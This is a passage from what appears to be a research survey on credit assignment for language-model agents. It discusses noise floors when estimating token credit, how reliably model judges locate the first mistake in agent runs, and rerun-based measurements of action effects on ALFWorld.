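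Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect at points where a model was nearly undecided between two tokens. The credit for a token was the success rate after it minus the success rate after the alternative. Matteson estimated this in three ways, with the same random seeds each time:

1. Resume from the internal state stored when the model first wrote the text.
2. Repeat the first run exactly.
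3. Clear the stored state and feed the text back in.

The second run measures the noise floor, which is how much the estimates differ when the researcher changes nothing. The main experiment used four continuations per token. Excluding estimates that were zero in every run, 15% changed between positive, zero and negative in the identical repeat, while feeding the text back changed 34%. Across six setups, the noise floor ranged from 9% to 23%, and feeding the text back added 14 to 28 percentage points.

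Most of these changes were to or from zero. Only 3.9% of the estimates in the main experiment switched between positive and negative, compared with 1.1% in the identical repeat. The average shift was also close to zero, so the effect should largely cancel when training averages over many steps.

Variation between identical runs matters more when researchers pick out individual "critical" tokens. Two identical runs selected sets that shared 84% of their combined tokens, and feeding the text back reduced the overlap to 68%. In the one setup Matteson tested, software that does the arithmetic the same way regardless of what else the hardware is processing removed every difference. Without such software, researchers can repeat some identical branches and report how often they disagree. In agent tasks, the repeats would also capture randomness in the environment.

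Matteson develops a tool for saving a model's exact state and so has a stake in the problem, but the experiments didn't need the tool.

### Checking where the blame fell

A better final score doesn't prove that a method blamed the right steps, as GiGPO's results showed, so this has to be tested separately. A common test is to have a strong model mark the faulty step and count how often the method picks the same one, as Zhu and colleagues did for FAULT.

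In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well models find the first mistake in an agent's work. People marked this mistake in software, computer-use and science runs, and two annotators usually chose the same step. The best of six leading models found that step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

If a judge is right 30% of the time, a method that always found the true mistake would agree with it in only 30% of runs, while a method that shared all the judge's errors would agree every time. High agreement could therefore mean that both models make the same errors. The judges included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Newer models may do better, as may any judge on simpler tasks such as ALFWorld, but someone would first have to check this against human labels. Rahman and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter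 model on such labels, and it located mistakes better than all six judges.

Rerunning the agent is a more direct test, but it takes many runs. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026; not the survey's author) measured the effects of actions at 172 turns from ALFWorld rollouts. At each turn, the agent tried its original action and four alternatives, with 16 continuations each. Zhang then repeated the measurement with new seeds, for 27,520 continuations in total. The two sets of runs agreed fairly well on the size of the effects, with a correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.33. Only 3 of the 172 turns had an effect clearly different from zero, and turns with almost no effect will be ranked almost at random.

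A model judge's scores had a median correlation of 0.11 with results from an earlier set of reruns. Those reruns used only three continuations per action, so noise in their results may partly explain the weak correlation.

Haiyue Zhang also tested whether step scores help an agent recover from failure. For each of 30 failed rollouts, Zhang used a score to pick the turn to change, one set of runs to pick the best alternative action there, and a second set to measure how often that action succeeded. Using separate sets prevents an alternative that got lucky in the first from looking better than it is. With two of the three scores, the new action succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than repeating the original one.

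That gain could come from the choice of action rather than the choice of turn. The advantage over the same procedure at random turns was 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to +13.3. Confirming an advantage of that size would take roughly 160 failed rollouts instead of 30.
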